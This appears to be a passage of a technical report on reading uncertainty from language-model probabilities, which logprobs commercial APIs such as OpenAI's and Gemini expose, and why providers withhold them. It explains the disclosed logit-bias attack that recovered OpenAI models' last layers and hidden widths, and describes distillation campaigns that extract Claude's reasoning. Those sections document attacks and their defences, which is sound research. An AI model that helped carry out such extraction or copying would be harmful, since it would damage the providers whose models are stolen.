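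$$D(z,c) = \frac{(w_{\hat c} - w_c)^\top z + b_{\hat c} - b_c}{\lVert w_{\hat c} - w_c \rVert}$$

They divide this by the distance of $z$ from the mean hidden state in training, then average over the most likely alternatives and over all tokens in the answer. A low result suggests a wrong answer.

The true training mean is impractical to compute for a large model, because the corpus is too big to process and a sample could be biased. Liu and colleagues instead use the point where the logits differ least from one another, which they can calculate from the last layer's weights. In a model without biases $b_v$, this point is the origin.

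The score can differ between hidden states that give the same probabilities. For example, if a vocabulary has only two tokens, with weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and no biases, the hidden states (3, 1) and (6, 4) both put the first token's logit 2 above the second's and so give it a probability of 0.88. Both states are also 1.41 from the boundary between the tokens. Dividing that by each state's distance from the origin gives scores of 0.45 and 0.20, so only the second state looks doubtful.

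The researchers compared this score with output perplexity on questions that require reasoning. The AUROC is for telling wrong answers from right ones.

| Questions | Llama-3.2-3B: perplexity | Llama-3.2-3B: boundary distance | Qwen-2.5-7B: perplexity | Qwen-2.5-7B: boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.632 | 0.692 | 0.619 | 0.725 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.696 | 0.764 | 0.715 | 0.772 |
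| AQuA (algebra) | 0.729 | 0.762 | 0.717 | 0.782 |

The gain was between 3 and 11 points, and the method took almost no extra time. Liu and colleagues note that the gain can shrink on trivia questions, where both right and wrong answers are only a few tokens long. Both models are open-weight chat models, so this result is better evidence about such systems than the BBC experiment, but it concerns wrong answers and does not show that the score would detect unfamiliar input. Hidden-state detectors are also vulnerable to confident errors, as Wang and colleagues found in their experiment with invented people.

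### Features for known and unknown names

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) looks for a more specific signal, one that indicates whether a model recognises the person or thing a question is about. It uses sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few directions chosen from a large set. Some directions marked names the model could recall facts about, and others marked names it did not recognise, such as those of unfamiliar athletes or films.

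The researchers also altered the hidden states along these directions to test whether the directions affect the answer or merely accompany recognition. This could make the model refuse questions about familiar names, or invent details about unfamiliar names when it would otherwise have refused. The autoencoders were trained on the pretrained model, yet the directions also controlled refusals in the chat model. This suggests that chat training used a signal that pretraining had created. In an initial look at the mechanism, the researchers found that the directions disrupt later parts of the network that normally carry facts about a name to the last token, where the answer begins.

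This is the most direct evidence that a model's hidden states can indicate a lack of knowledge. It covers only part of the third meaning of "unfamiliar", an input beyond the model's knowledge. A model can recognise a footballer's name but lack information about where he went to school. It can also lack the answer to a question that contains no unknown names, such as whether tomorrow's flight to Paris will be late.

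## Which probabilities commercial APIs return

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its hidden states and every probability it computes. Most businesses instead rent a model through an API, which lets their software send a prompt to the provider and receive a reply. The provider's computers calculate hidden states and next-token probabilities to generate that reply, but the customer receives only what the provider chooses to send.

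### Levels of access

The table lists what an API could return, and which of the measures in the earlier sections a customer could then compute.

| What the API returns | What the customer can compute |
|---|---|
| Text only | No measure based on the model's own probabilities |
| The logprob of each generated token | Perplexity of the answer; its least likely token |
| The few most likely tokens at each output position | An estimate of the entropy at that position; the gap between the first and second choices |
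| The logprob of each prompt token | Perplexity of the input; surprisal of each input token; the likelihood ratio, if two suitable models both return these logprobs |
| The full distribution at every position | Exact entropy; surprisal minus entropy; oddballness |
| Hidden states | Mahalanobis distances; AP-OOD; features that mark unknown names |

An API can offer some of these without the ones above them. For instance, it could return the logprobs of the prompt's tokens but no alternatives, which would be enough to compute the input's perplexity but not the entropy at any position. A list of the top 20 tokens is enough to compute oddballness whenever the actual token is on it.

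Several companies also sell embeddings, but these usually come from separate models, like the ones T3 uses, rather than from the chat model's hidden states.

### Output logprobs do not give the perplexity of the input

According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page, the `logprobs` option in the Chat Completions API returns log probabilities only for "each output token returned in the content of message". A second option, `top_logprobs`, also returns up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each of those positions, though sometimes fewer than requested. The API has no option that returns the logprobs of the prompt.

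Output logprobs do not measure how probable the prompt was. If a model answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.99 to both "What is the capital of France?" and a misspelled version of the question, the customer sees a logprob of −0.01 each time, even if the prompts have perplexities of 15 and 3,000.

Asking the model to repeat the prompt would not help, because any string is easy to predict right after the model has read it. If the model gives every token of the copy a probability of 0.999, the perplexity of the copy is 1.001, even if the prompt was gibberish.

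A customer of this API can therefore measure a model's uncertainty about its answer, if the model supports logprobs, but cannot compute prompt perplexity, find an unexpected token in a prompt, or use the likelihood ratio that Zhang and colleagues tested.

### What truncation does to entropy

Entropy is a sum over every token in the vocabulary, so a list of the top few tokens gives only part of it. Let the API return the $k$ highest probabilities, $p_1$ to $p_k$, and let $r$ be the probability left over for all other tokens. Adding up only the reported terms gives

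$$H_k = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i$$

This is never higher than the true entropy, because every missing token with a probability above 0 adds a positive term.

Suppose that an API returns three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Then $H_3$ is 0.90 nats and $r$ is 0.2. The true entropy depends on how the model spread the remaining 0.2:

| Tokens that share the remaining 0.2 equally | True entropy (nats) |
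|---|---|
| 2 | 1.36 |
| 1,000 | 2.60 |
| All 99,997 others in a vocabulary of 100,000 | 3.52 |

The customer sees the same three numbers in every case. Some programs rescale the reported probabilities to add up to 1, but here rescaling also gives 0.90.

The reported numbers do put limits on the true entropy $H$. No missing token can be more probable than $p_k$, the least probable token on the list, and the spread is widest when all the missing tokens are equally likely. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens,

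$$H_k + r\log\frac{1}{p_k} \;\le\; H \;\le\; H_k + r\log\frac{V-k}{r}$$

When the model is confident, the upper and lower limits on the entropy are close together. If the top 20 tokens have a total probability of 0.999, the remaining tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000 add at most about 0.02 nats. The possible error grows as the model becomes less certain, which is when the customer most needs the figure.

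Truncation can even make the less certain of two answers look more certain. In the earlier example of a thousand equally likely names, the true entropy is 6.91 nats, but the top 20 names have a total probability of only 0.02, and $H_{20}$ is 0.14. For the even split between the two medieval brothers, the reported tokens cover all the probability, and the estimate is the correct 0.69. Rescaling restores the order but raises the estimate for the names only to 3.00. The lower limit in the formula gives 6.91, because the hidden names are exactly as likely as the reported ones. A customer should therefore keep track of $r$.

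The distortion matters less if the customer compares each answer with reference answers truncated in the same way, as the Calibrated Entropy Score does.

Truncation does not affect the perplexity of the answer, which requires only the logprob of each token the model wrote. However, a commenter in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* claims, without giving evidence, that OpenAI calculates the logprobs it returns separately, hiding information about special tokens and masking the probability of any written token that ranked below the top 20. If this is right, the perplexity of an answer can be wrong whenever the model picks a very unlikely token, and such tokens affect perplexity most.

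### How OpenAI's access changed

A customer may receive no logprobs because the provider never offered the ones requested, has removed them, or offers them only for certain models and settings. The request may also have failed. OpenAI's history has examples of all four.

OpenAI's first commercial text API, which opened in 2020 with GPT-3, returned logprobs for the prompt's tokens if a developer set it to repeat the prompt at the start of the reply and to include logprobs. OpenAI later stopped accepting the two options together for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a newer model on the same API. The Chat Completions API, which followed in March 2023, has never had an option for prompt logprobs.

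At first that API did not return output logprobs either. OpenAI added them on 15 December 2023, according to its *Changelog* (2026). In 2024, after researchers used logprobs to recover part of a model's parameters, OpenAI restricted how customers could combine them with other options.

The next restriction came with reasoning models, which write a chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview, in September 2024, and a reply in the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* says that no reasoning model had offered logprobs since then. The user who started the thread had used logprobs from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to judge how far to trust answers based on retrieved documents, but had to remove this check after moving to GPT-5 mini. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* supports the reply's account for the original GPT-5 family, stating that requests for logprobs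 from GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano raise an error.

GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, let developers switch reasoning off by setting the "reasoning effort" to "none", and GPT-5.2 kept this setting. According to the same guide, GPT-5.2 supports logprobs only at that setting, and requesting them at any other setting returns an error on both models. The available probabilities therefore describe answers written without reasoning, and they may be a poor guide to how reliable the same model is when it reasons first.

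### Conflicting reports on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2

Users have had trouble getting logprobs even with reasoning off. The thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* opens with a developer's report that requests to GPT-5.2 that had worked until a few days earlier now produced a server error, though the same requests still worked with GPT-5.1. Another user tried several forms of the request on four models and could not reproduce the error, but found a different failure. In this API, called Responses, one setting includes logprobs in the reply and another sets the number of alternatives.

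| Request, according to that user | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Include logprobs | Works | Works |
| Choose a number of alternatives, without including logprobs | Reply arrives without logprobs | Reply arrives without logprobs |
| Include logprobs and one alternative | Works | Works |
| Include logprobs and two or more alternatives | Works, tested up to five | Server error |

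A third participant later found that GPT-5.4 returned 20 alternatives, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. The results probably differ because the users tested different models and settings at different times, while OpenAI was changing its servers.

When OpenAI refuses a request on purpose, the API gives a reason, such as "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". The errors in the table had the code 500, which means the server failed, and their text suggested trying again. They look more like a fault than a decision to withdraw the feature, so they do not contradict the rule in OpenAI's guide.

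Another fault produced no error. The developer who started the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* wanted to use logprobs as a simple measure of confidence in classification labels. With reasoning off, GPT-5.1 returned nine logprobs in reply to "Hello!". When the developer repeated the request with Structured Outputs, a feature that forces the reply into a fixed format, the list was empty. GPT-5.2 behaved the same way, but GPT-4.1 returned logprobs with Structured Outputs.

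If an API returns an empty list of logprobs, a monitoring program that adds them up gets 0, which corresponds to a probability of 1. A missing measurement can therefore look like complete certainty. Software that relies on logprobs should check that there is one for each token in the answer.

### OpenAI's models in late 2026

OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support logprobs. The model also cannot run with reasoning off. For the rest of the GPT-6 family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove any request for logprobs unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Sol lacks that setting, so it cannot return logprobs. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra have it, and the guide implies, without stating, that logprobs work with these three when reasoning is off.

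OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, launched on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls Astra the company's new frontier model. The sample request and reply in the Chat Completions reference use Astra but don't show whether it supports logprobs. The logprobs field in the reply is empty, but the request doesn't ask for logprobs. The reply is dated March 2025, so OpenAI appears to have put the new model's name into an old example.

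The table is current as of late November 2026. It covers only output logprobs because the Chat Completions API has no option to return prompt logprobs for any model.

| Model | Released | Output logprobs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Yes | User's test |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | August 2025 | No | OpenAI's documentation |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | Only with reasoning off | OpenAI's documentation; users report some failures |
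| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Only with reasoning off | OpenAI's documentation; users report some failures |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | No | OpenAI's documentation |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | Only with reasoning off | Implied by OpenAI's documentation |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September 2026 | No | OpenAI's documentation |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October 2026 | Only with reasoning off | Implied by OpenAI's documentation |
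| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November 2026 | Unconfirmed | The sample reply does not settle it |

The tests of output probabilities on OpenAI models in the earlier sections used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini. Researchers outside OpenAI cannot repeat these tests on GPT-6 Astra to check whether the results carry over.

### Google's Gemini models

The evidence on Google's models comes from users' posts on Google's developer forum. Some replies appear to be from Google staff, but a forum reply is weaker evidence than documentation.

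J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, reports that logprobs worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the two newer models in the title. J_Kvt had tried Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses, and Google AI Studio, its service for developers, and asked whether this was a bug or a deliberate choice. Someone replied, without giving a reason, that the models are working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". If the reply is accurate, Google withdrew the feature from the whole 3.X generation.

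Access to logprobs had been unreliable before that. In another thread, *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, a user describes trying to use them for almost a year. They worked at times, then only through Vertex AI, then through the ordinary Gemini API as well. After both had worked for a few months, the user lost access again. This is one person's experience, and some of the trouble came from changes to Google's software package that altered how developers had to request logprobs.

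Access to logprobs can also depend on which interface a customer uses. LossFunctionary reports in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* being able to request them through Vertex AI with the older `generateContent` method, but finding no such option in Google's newer Interactions API. Someone replied that the omission was intentional, because Google had simplified the new interface by removing "candidates", the alternative complete answers to one prompt, so that developers receive only the best answer. Removing candidates doesn't explain the missing logprobs, since an API can return token probabilities for a single answer.

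Google also lets developers reach Gemini through an interface that imitates OpenAI's. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin requested logprobs from Gemini 2.0 Flash through this interface and got an error message that the field did not exist. Someone replied that the interface did not yet support them. A developer who moves an application from OpenAI's models to Gemini therefore cannot assume that every option will still work.

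| Model or interface | Output logprobs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | User's report |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | User's report; a reply says this is intended |
| Interactions API | No option | User's report; a reply says this is intended |
| OpenAI-compatible interface, with Gemini 2.0 Flash | Error | User's report; a reply says "not yet supported" |

### Other providers and hosts of open-weight models

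Providers' rules differed widely in 2025. The API references of Anthropic and Mistral listed no option for logprobs, while xAI's listed an option to return logprobs for up to eight alternative tokens at each output position. DeepSeek's API returned output logprobs from its ordinary chat model, with up to 20 alternatives, but returned an error if developers requested them from its reasoning model. All four companies have since released newer models, and their rules may have changed.

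Companies that host open-weight models and sell access to them run the whole network, so they can return anything from text alone to hidden states. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, has an option for prompt logprobs, but each host decides whether its customers may use it. If a host refuses, the customer can switch to another or download the model and run it.

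## How probabilities expose a model's parameters and help others copy it

Providers have two security reasons for withholding probabilities. A customer who collects enough of them may be able to calculate some of the model's secret parameters, and a competitor can use them to train an imitation, which is called distillation. Researchers have shown that both are possible, but whether a provider is justified in withholding all probabilities also depends on which ones the API would return, what other options it offers, and what a competitor could do without the probabilities.

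### Why logits reveal the size of the hidden state

A typical language model computes its logits $u$ by multiplying the final hidden state $h$ by a fixed matrix $W$:

$$u = Wh$$

The matrix has a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each number in the hidden state. The length of the hidden state is the model's hidden dimension, or width. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096 computes all 100,000 logits from a hidden state of only 4,096 numbers.

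Suppose that a toy model has five tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and that its last layer computes the logits $x$, $y$, $x+y$, $2x+y$ and $x-y$. Three prompts might give these results:

| Prompt | Hidden state | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 4, −1 |
| Second | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 7, 2 |
| Third | (5, 0) | 5, 0, 5, 10, 5 |

The third list of logits is twice the second minus the first. Any three lists from this model are linearly dependent, meaning that at least one is a combination of the others, because any three hidden states of two numbers each are too. An outsider who never sees the hidden states can still infer their length by collecting lists until every new one is a combination of earlier ones. This happens after two lists here and would happen after 4,096 in a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096.

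APIs hide very little by returning logprobs instead of logits. A logprob is the logit minus a constant that is the same for every token in the list, so subtracting the list's mean removes the constant. Rounding causes more trouble because it keeps real lists from being exactly linearly dependent. Researchers therefore measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction and look for the point where the variation suddenly drops to almost nothing.

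In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tried this on six open-weight models whose widths they knew. Their estimate was within one of the true width for five of them. For the smallest version of GPT-2, it was 757 instead of 768 because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

### The last layer of two OpenAI models

An outsider can also use the same lists of logits to recover the matrix $W$ multiplied by an unknown square matrix. In the toy model, the outsider cannot tell whether the hidden state holds $x$ and $y$ or, say, $x+y$ and $x-y$, because a suitable change to $W$ would produce the same logits either way.

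With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on five of its commercial models. For under $20 in total, they recovered the entire last layer of two small models, ada and babbage, and confirmed for the first time that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. After allowing for the unknown square matrix, the typical error in a recovered weight was less than 0.001. They also found the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo, which was then much more widely used. OpenAI confirmed the figure but asked them not to publish it. They estimated that recovering the last layer of one version of gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000 in queries, but did not attempt it.

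The last layer is a small part of a large model. In the open-weight model LLaMA 7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 and a width of 4,096, it contains about 131 million weights, roughly 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer, and no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, because those are not linear. Their result mattered because nobody had previously extracted precise information about the parameters of a deployed transformer, and because providers can't be sure that later attacks will be limited to the last layer.

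### Which API features the leak needed

No commercial API known to the researchers returned the full list of logits. OpenAI's API returned logprobs for only the five most likely tokens, far too few for the calculation. The attack was possible because the API also offered logit bias, an option that raises or lowers the logits of tokens the customer chooses. Developers use it to ban words or steer a reply. The researchers used it with logprobs to measure tokens that would otherwise have fallen outside the top five.

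Every version of the attack required logit bias. Some versions didn't need logprobs, though Carlini and colleagues estimate that having both options made the attack about ten times cheaper. Prompt logprobs would have reduced the cost further, because a single request could have revealed values at every position in a prompt, but OpenAI had already stopped customers from combining the options that returned prompt logprobs.

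Output logprobs alone would not have been enough for any method known at the time. To find the model's width, an attacker needs logits for the same set of tokens across many prompts, and the set must be larger than the hidden dimension. A top-20 list shows only 20 tokens, and they change from one prompt to the next. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) states that there was no known way to recover full outputs from an API without logit bias. This does not prove that no such method exists, and Carlini and colleagues warn that other options, such as an unrestricted temperature setting, might also leak logits.

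A short list of logprobs reveals little about the rest of the distribution, even to someone who already has the model's last layer. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) calculates that $d+1$ logprobs at one position determine all the others, where $d$ is the hidden dimension. The extra one is needed to determine the constant in the logprobs. In tests on seven open-weight models with widths from 2,048 to 8,192, the reconstructed distribution became practically exact at $d+1$ logprobs for five models and at $d$ for the other two, where the remaining error was already too small to matter. Even the narrowest of these models requires about a hundred times as many logprobs as a list of 20 provides.

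Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack to the affected companies before publishing it, and OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested that providers could remove logit bias, replace it with a list of forbidden tokens, refuse requests that combine it with logprobs, or add noise to the logits. Removing logit bias would stop all the attacks in the paper without removing access to output logprobs. The attack is therefore a good reason to restrict combinations of options, but a weak reason for withholding logprobs from a customer who only wants to know how probable the words of an answer were.

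### What a rival gains and what a customer can check

Finlayson and colleagues discovered the same weakness independently and were much less worried about it. They point out that knowing a model's width doesn't let a competitor recover the full parameters of the last layer or improve their own model. The width doesn't determine the total number of parameters either. Their measurements suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo had a width of at most about 4,600 to 4,650, and they guessed that the true figure was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs would push the estimate up. Known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, but gpt-3.5-turbo could have many more if it was a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token.

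Finlayson and colleagues also argue that the relations among logits are useful to customers because they identify the model. In the toy model, the third logit is always the sum of the first two, whatever the prompt. A model with a different last layer will almost certainly break this rule. They demonstrated this on Pythia-70M, an open-weight model whose developers published copies from many stages of its training. An output from one stage fitted the relations for that stage but not those for the stages just before and after it.

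A customer who repeats such a test can learn what kind of change a provider has made:

| What the customer sees | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same logits and same relations | No update |
| Different logits but same relations | New hidden instructions, or training that left the last layer alone |
| Different relations | Training that changed the last layer, or a different model |

In the second row's test, a small change in the logits does not prove that the model was updated. Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API could return slightly different probabilities for the same request, perhaps because several copies of the model were running on different hardware. The test could also expose a company that sells access to someone else's open-weight model under its own name, though the company could avoid detection by fine-tuning the model slightly first.

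For this test, the customer needs the same full lists of logits that an attacker needs to recover the last layer. A provider that blocks the attack therefore also prevents the test, unless it gives trusted auditors separate access. Finlayson and colleagues thought the benefits outweighed the harm and that providers didn't need to change their APIs. Their argument is convincing for the model's width, which a provider could simply publish, but weaker for the weights, because nobody knows how future attacks might use them.

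### What a student model learns from a full distribution

Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". In its classic form, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities at every position. If $p_T$ is the teacher's distribution over the next token $v$ and $p_S$ is the student's, training reduces the divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_v p_T(v) \log \frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

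which is 0 only when the two distributions are identical.

Suppose a teacher continues "Tomorrow it will be" with "wet" (probability 0.6), "dry" (0.3) or "cold" (0.1), and an untrained student gives each word a probability of one third. Each training step pushes each of the student's logits in proportion to the target probability minus the student's current probability. If the student has the teacher's full distribution, the targets are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If it has only the teacher's text, and the teacher happened to write "dry", the target is 1 for "dry" and 0 for the other words.

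| Token | Teacher | Student at the start | Push from the full distribution | Push from the sampled word "dry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wet | 0.6 | 0.33 | +0.27 | −0.33 |
| dry | 0.3 | 0.33 | −0.03 | +0.67 |
| cold | 0.1 | 0.33 | −0.23 | −0.33 |

Training on the full distribution immediately moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. Training on only the sampled word makes "wet" less likely, although the teacher gives it the highest probability, and doesn't show the student that "cold" is the least likely of the three. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) makes a similar point, that text contains the teacher's final choice but not its uncertainty about the alternatives.

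Over many samples, the pushes from text average out to exactly those from the full distribution, so a student trained on text moves toward the same target but needs more data. Estimating the 0.6 to within about 0.05 (one standard error) would take roughly 100 samples of the same next word, while a single reading of the distribution gives it exactly. In practice, a distiller would rarely ask for the same word 100 times, because the student can also learn from similar sentences elsewhere.

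Probabilities are also harder to copy from than text when the two models use different tokenizers, the components that cut text into tokens. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that matching the teacher token by token requires a shared tokenizer. If the teacher splits a word into two pieces and the student splits it into three, their probabilities refer to different pieces of text. Researchers have ways to align different tokenizers, but a competitor would need this extra step before using another company's logprobs.

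### How much the top few tokens add

A provider deciding whether to return 20 logprobs per position would benefit from comparing a student trained on a teacher's text with one trained on the same text plus the top 20 logprobs. There seems to be no good published measurement of that difference for current models. Khanbayov and Kurban measured a similar difference, between students that learned from the top $k$ probabilities and students that learned from the full distribution.

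One test used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to train one with 1 billion. The student's perplexity on new text was 12.15 when it trained on the top 256 tokens and 11.66, about 4% lower, when it trained on the full distribution. In two tests with Qwen3 models, students did slightly better with the top 1,024 tokens than with the full distribution. The choice of models mattered more than the number of tokens. Switching between three teacher–student pairs changed the students' divergence from their teachers by a factor of up to 1.92, while going from 64 tokens to 1,024 changed it by a factor of only 1.13.

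These results come from students that learned from text prepared in advance. Using a short list worsened the results much more when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for text the student itself had written (on-policy distillation). Where the teacher was fairly sure of the next token, the divergence was 0.45 with the top 100 tokens and 0.42 with the full distribution. Where the teacher was less sure, it was 4.03 with the top 100 tokens and 0.59 with the full distribution.

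Most of these methods rescale the reported probabilities to add up to 1, which is part of the problem. Suppose a teacher puts 80% of its probability on four tokens and a student puts only 40% on them, but divides it in the same proportions. After rescaling, the two look identical, so training doesn't correct the student, even though the true divergence is 0.34 nats. An API that returns ordinary logprobs also reveals the total probability of all the other tokens, so a careful distiller could train the student to match that too.

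According to Khanbayov and Kurban's review, earlier studies disagree about whether short lists do any harm. Several found truncation harmless or even helpful, while others found that it worsened calibration or removed tokens that determined which tool a model should use. A list of 20 may still be useful to a distiller. It is least complete when the teacher is unsure, but a single sampled word is also the poorest guide to the teacher's probabilities in those cases.

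Prompt logprobs might be more useful to a distiller than output logprobs, because they would show how the teacher rates text that someone else wrote. If a student writes that a treaty dates from 1659 and the teacher gives that year a probability of 0.02, the distiller knows which token to correct. One pass would score a whole answer without the teacher having to write anything. On-policy distillation uses this kind of feedback. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the problem for researchers who lack it, who must extract guidance from the teacher's own replies and then apply it to the different replies that the student writes.

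### Copying from text alone

Researchers have found ways to copy models without token probabilities. According to *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), the standard way to copy a closed model is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's responses. *SODA* (2026) says that anyone who distils GPT-5 or Claude has, in practice, access only to text. It describes a more elaborate method that trains a second network to tell the teacher's replies from the student's, then trains the student to write replies that the network mistakes for the teacher's. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) reports that developers of smaller models routinely train them on reasoning written by leading models, and argues that anyone with API access can reproduce a substantial part of a model's abilities for a fraction of the original cost.

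The AI companies' own complaints point the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Laboratory | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning and grading of answers |
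| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

The methods in Anthropic's account all involve text. DeepSeek, for example, asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which produced training material for a reasoning model. Anthropic's API reference listed no option for logprobs in 2025, so the three companies accused presumably worked without them. If the accusations are accurate, withholding logprobs did not stop these companies from copying Claude on a large scale.

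OpenAI made a similar complaint that month in a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories. A distiller needs only text for the methods OpenAI described, which it said had moved beyond collecting chains of reasoning to combine synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and training on preferences between answers.

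In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported further attacks by seven laboratories based in China. One laboratory had sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning, and then used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. Anthropic also says its research found large gains from distillation with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

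*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The models it lists as targets include both GPT-4o, which returned output logprobs, and GPT-5, which did not. The advisory recommends three immediate actions, none of which concerns logprobs: detecting suspicious accounts and prompts, subtly altering the replies sent to suspected distillers, and sharing intelligence between companies.

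Anthropic and OpenAI have a stake in these claims because they compete with the companies they accuse. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has rejected the allegations. Some of the advisory's dates are also hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025. One of the two models that DeepSeek is said to have trained this way was released even earlier, in early 2025. Researchers openly copy models from their text, so the public evidence shows that the method works, but it doesn't show how much of any one company's progress came from it.

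### What providers protect most

Anthropic's defences against distillation centre on reasoning rather than logprobs, which suggests that logprobs aren't the main thing distillers want. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026), the company says its newest measures have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. That figure refers to reasoning tokens, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic calls these tokens "the most valuable kind of data" for distillers, as quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The measures include tighter control over how reasoning moves between accounts, a classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and bans. The figure comes from Anthropic's internal evaluations, as Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir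 trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes, and the company doesn't know how long the defences will work against new techniques.

It makes sense that reasoning is so useful for training a student model. A final answer of "1648" gives the student one fact, and its logprob adds only the probability the teacher model assigned to it. A written chain of reasoning might show how the teacher broke up the problem, which approach it abandoned and how it checked the result. The student can imitate all of this, even if its tokenizer differs from the teacher's.

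Withholding logprobs probably still raises the cost of copying. Someone distilling a model from text alone needs more output to learn the same distribution, and every extra request costs money and gives the provider another chance to notice. But nobody has published a good estimate of how much the cost rises, and the campaigns Anthropic describes suggest that well-funded competitors can afford it. Withholding logprobs also takes them away from honest customers who use them to monitor their own systems.

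Distillers can also get a model's outputs without querying the provider. Anthropic's September report says that laboratories buy transcripts of other people's conversations with American models, often from resellers who saved them without the users' knowledge. Tom's Hardware describes this trade as hard to stop. Refusing to return logprobs hardly reduces what these buyers receive, because a transcript would include logprobs only if the original user's software had requested and stored them.

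## Other reasons for withholding probabilities

After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their attack on OpenAI's and Google's models in 2024, both companies changed the API features it relied on. This is the clearest public case of providers restricting logprobs for a known reason. The companies did not explain most later restrictions; they either announced a rule or began returning errors.

### What the companies have said

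OpenAI's error messages state rules, such as the ban on logprobs with reasoning models, but give no reasons for them. One refusal, quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reads "You are not allowed to request logprobs from this model".

In July 2025, Google promoted logprobs in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, which offered developers "a deeper view into the model's choices" and suggested using them for classification, autocomplete and checking answers based on retrieved documents. That October, requests for logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash began to fail, according to users in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*. One user looked for an announcement and found none. Users of Gemini 3 and 3.1 on Vertex AI later reported the same problem in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*. The reply to J_Kvt on Google's forum confirmed that the change was intentional but gave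 no reason.

Microsoft resells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. When Pathak (2024) asked *Does gpt-4-1106-preview support logprobs?*, a Microsoft employee replied that newer models, including GPT-4, lacked the option and that a team was working on it. This suggests that, at least in that case, logprobs were missing because the engineering was unfinished. Anthropic does not appear to have published a reason for leaving logprobs out of its API.

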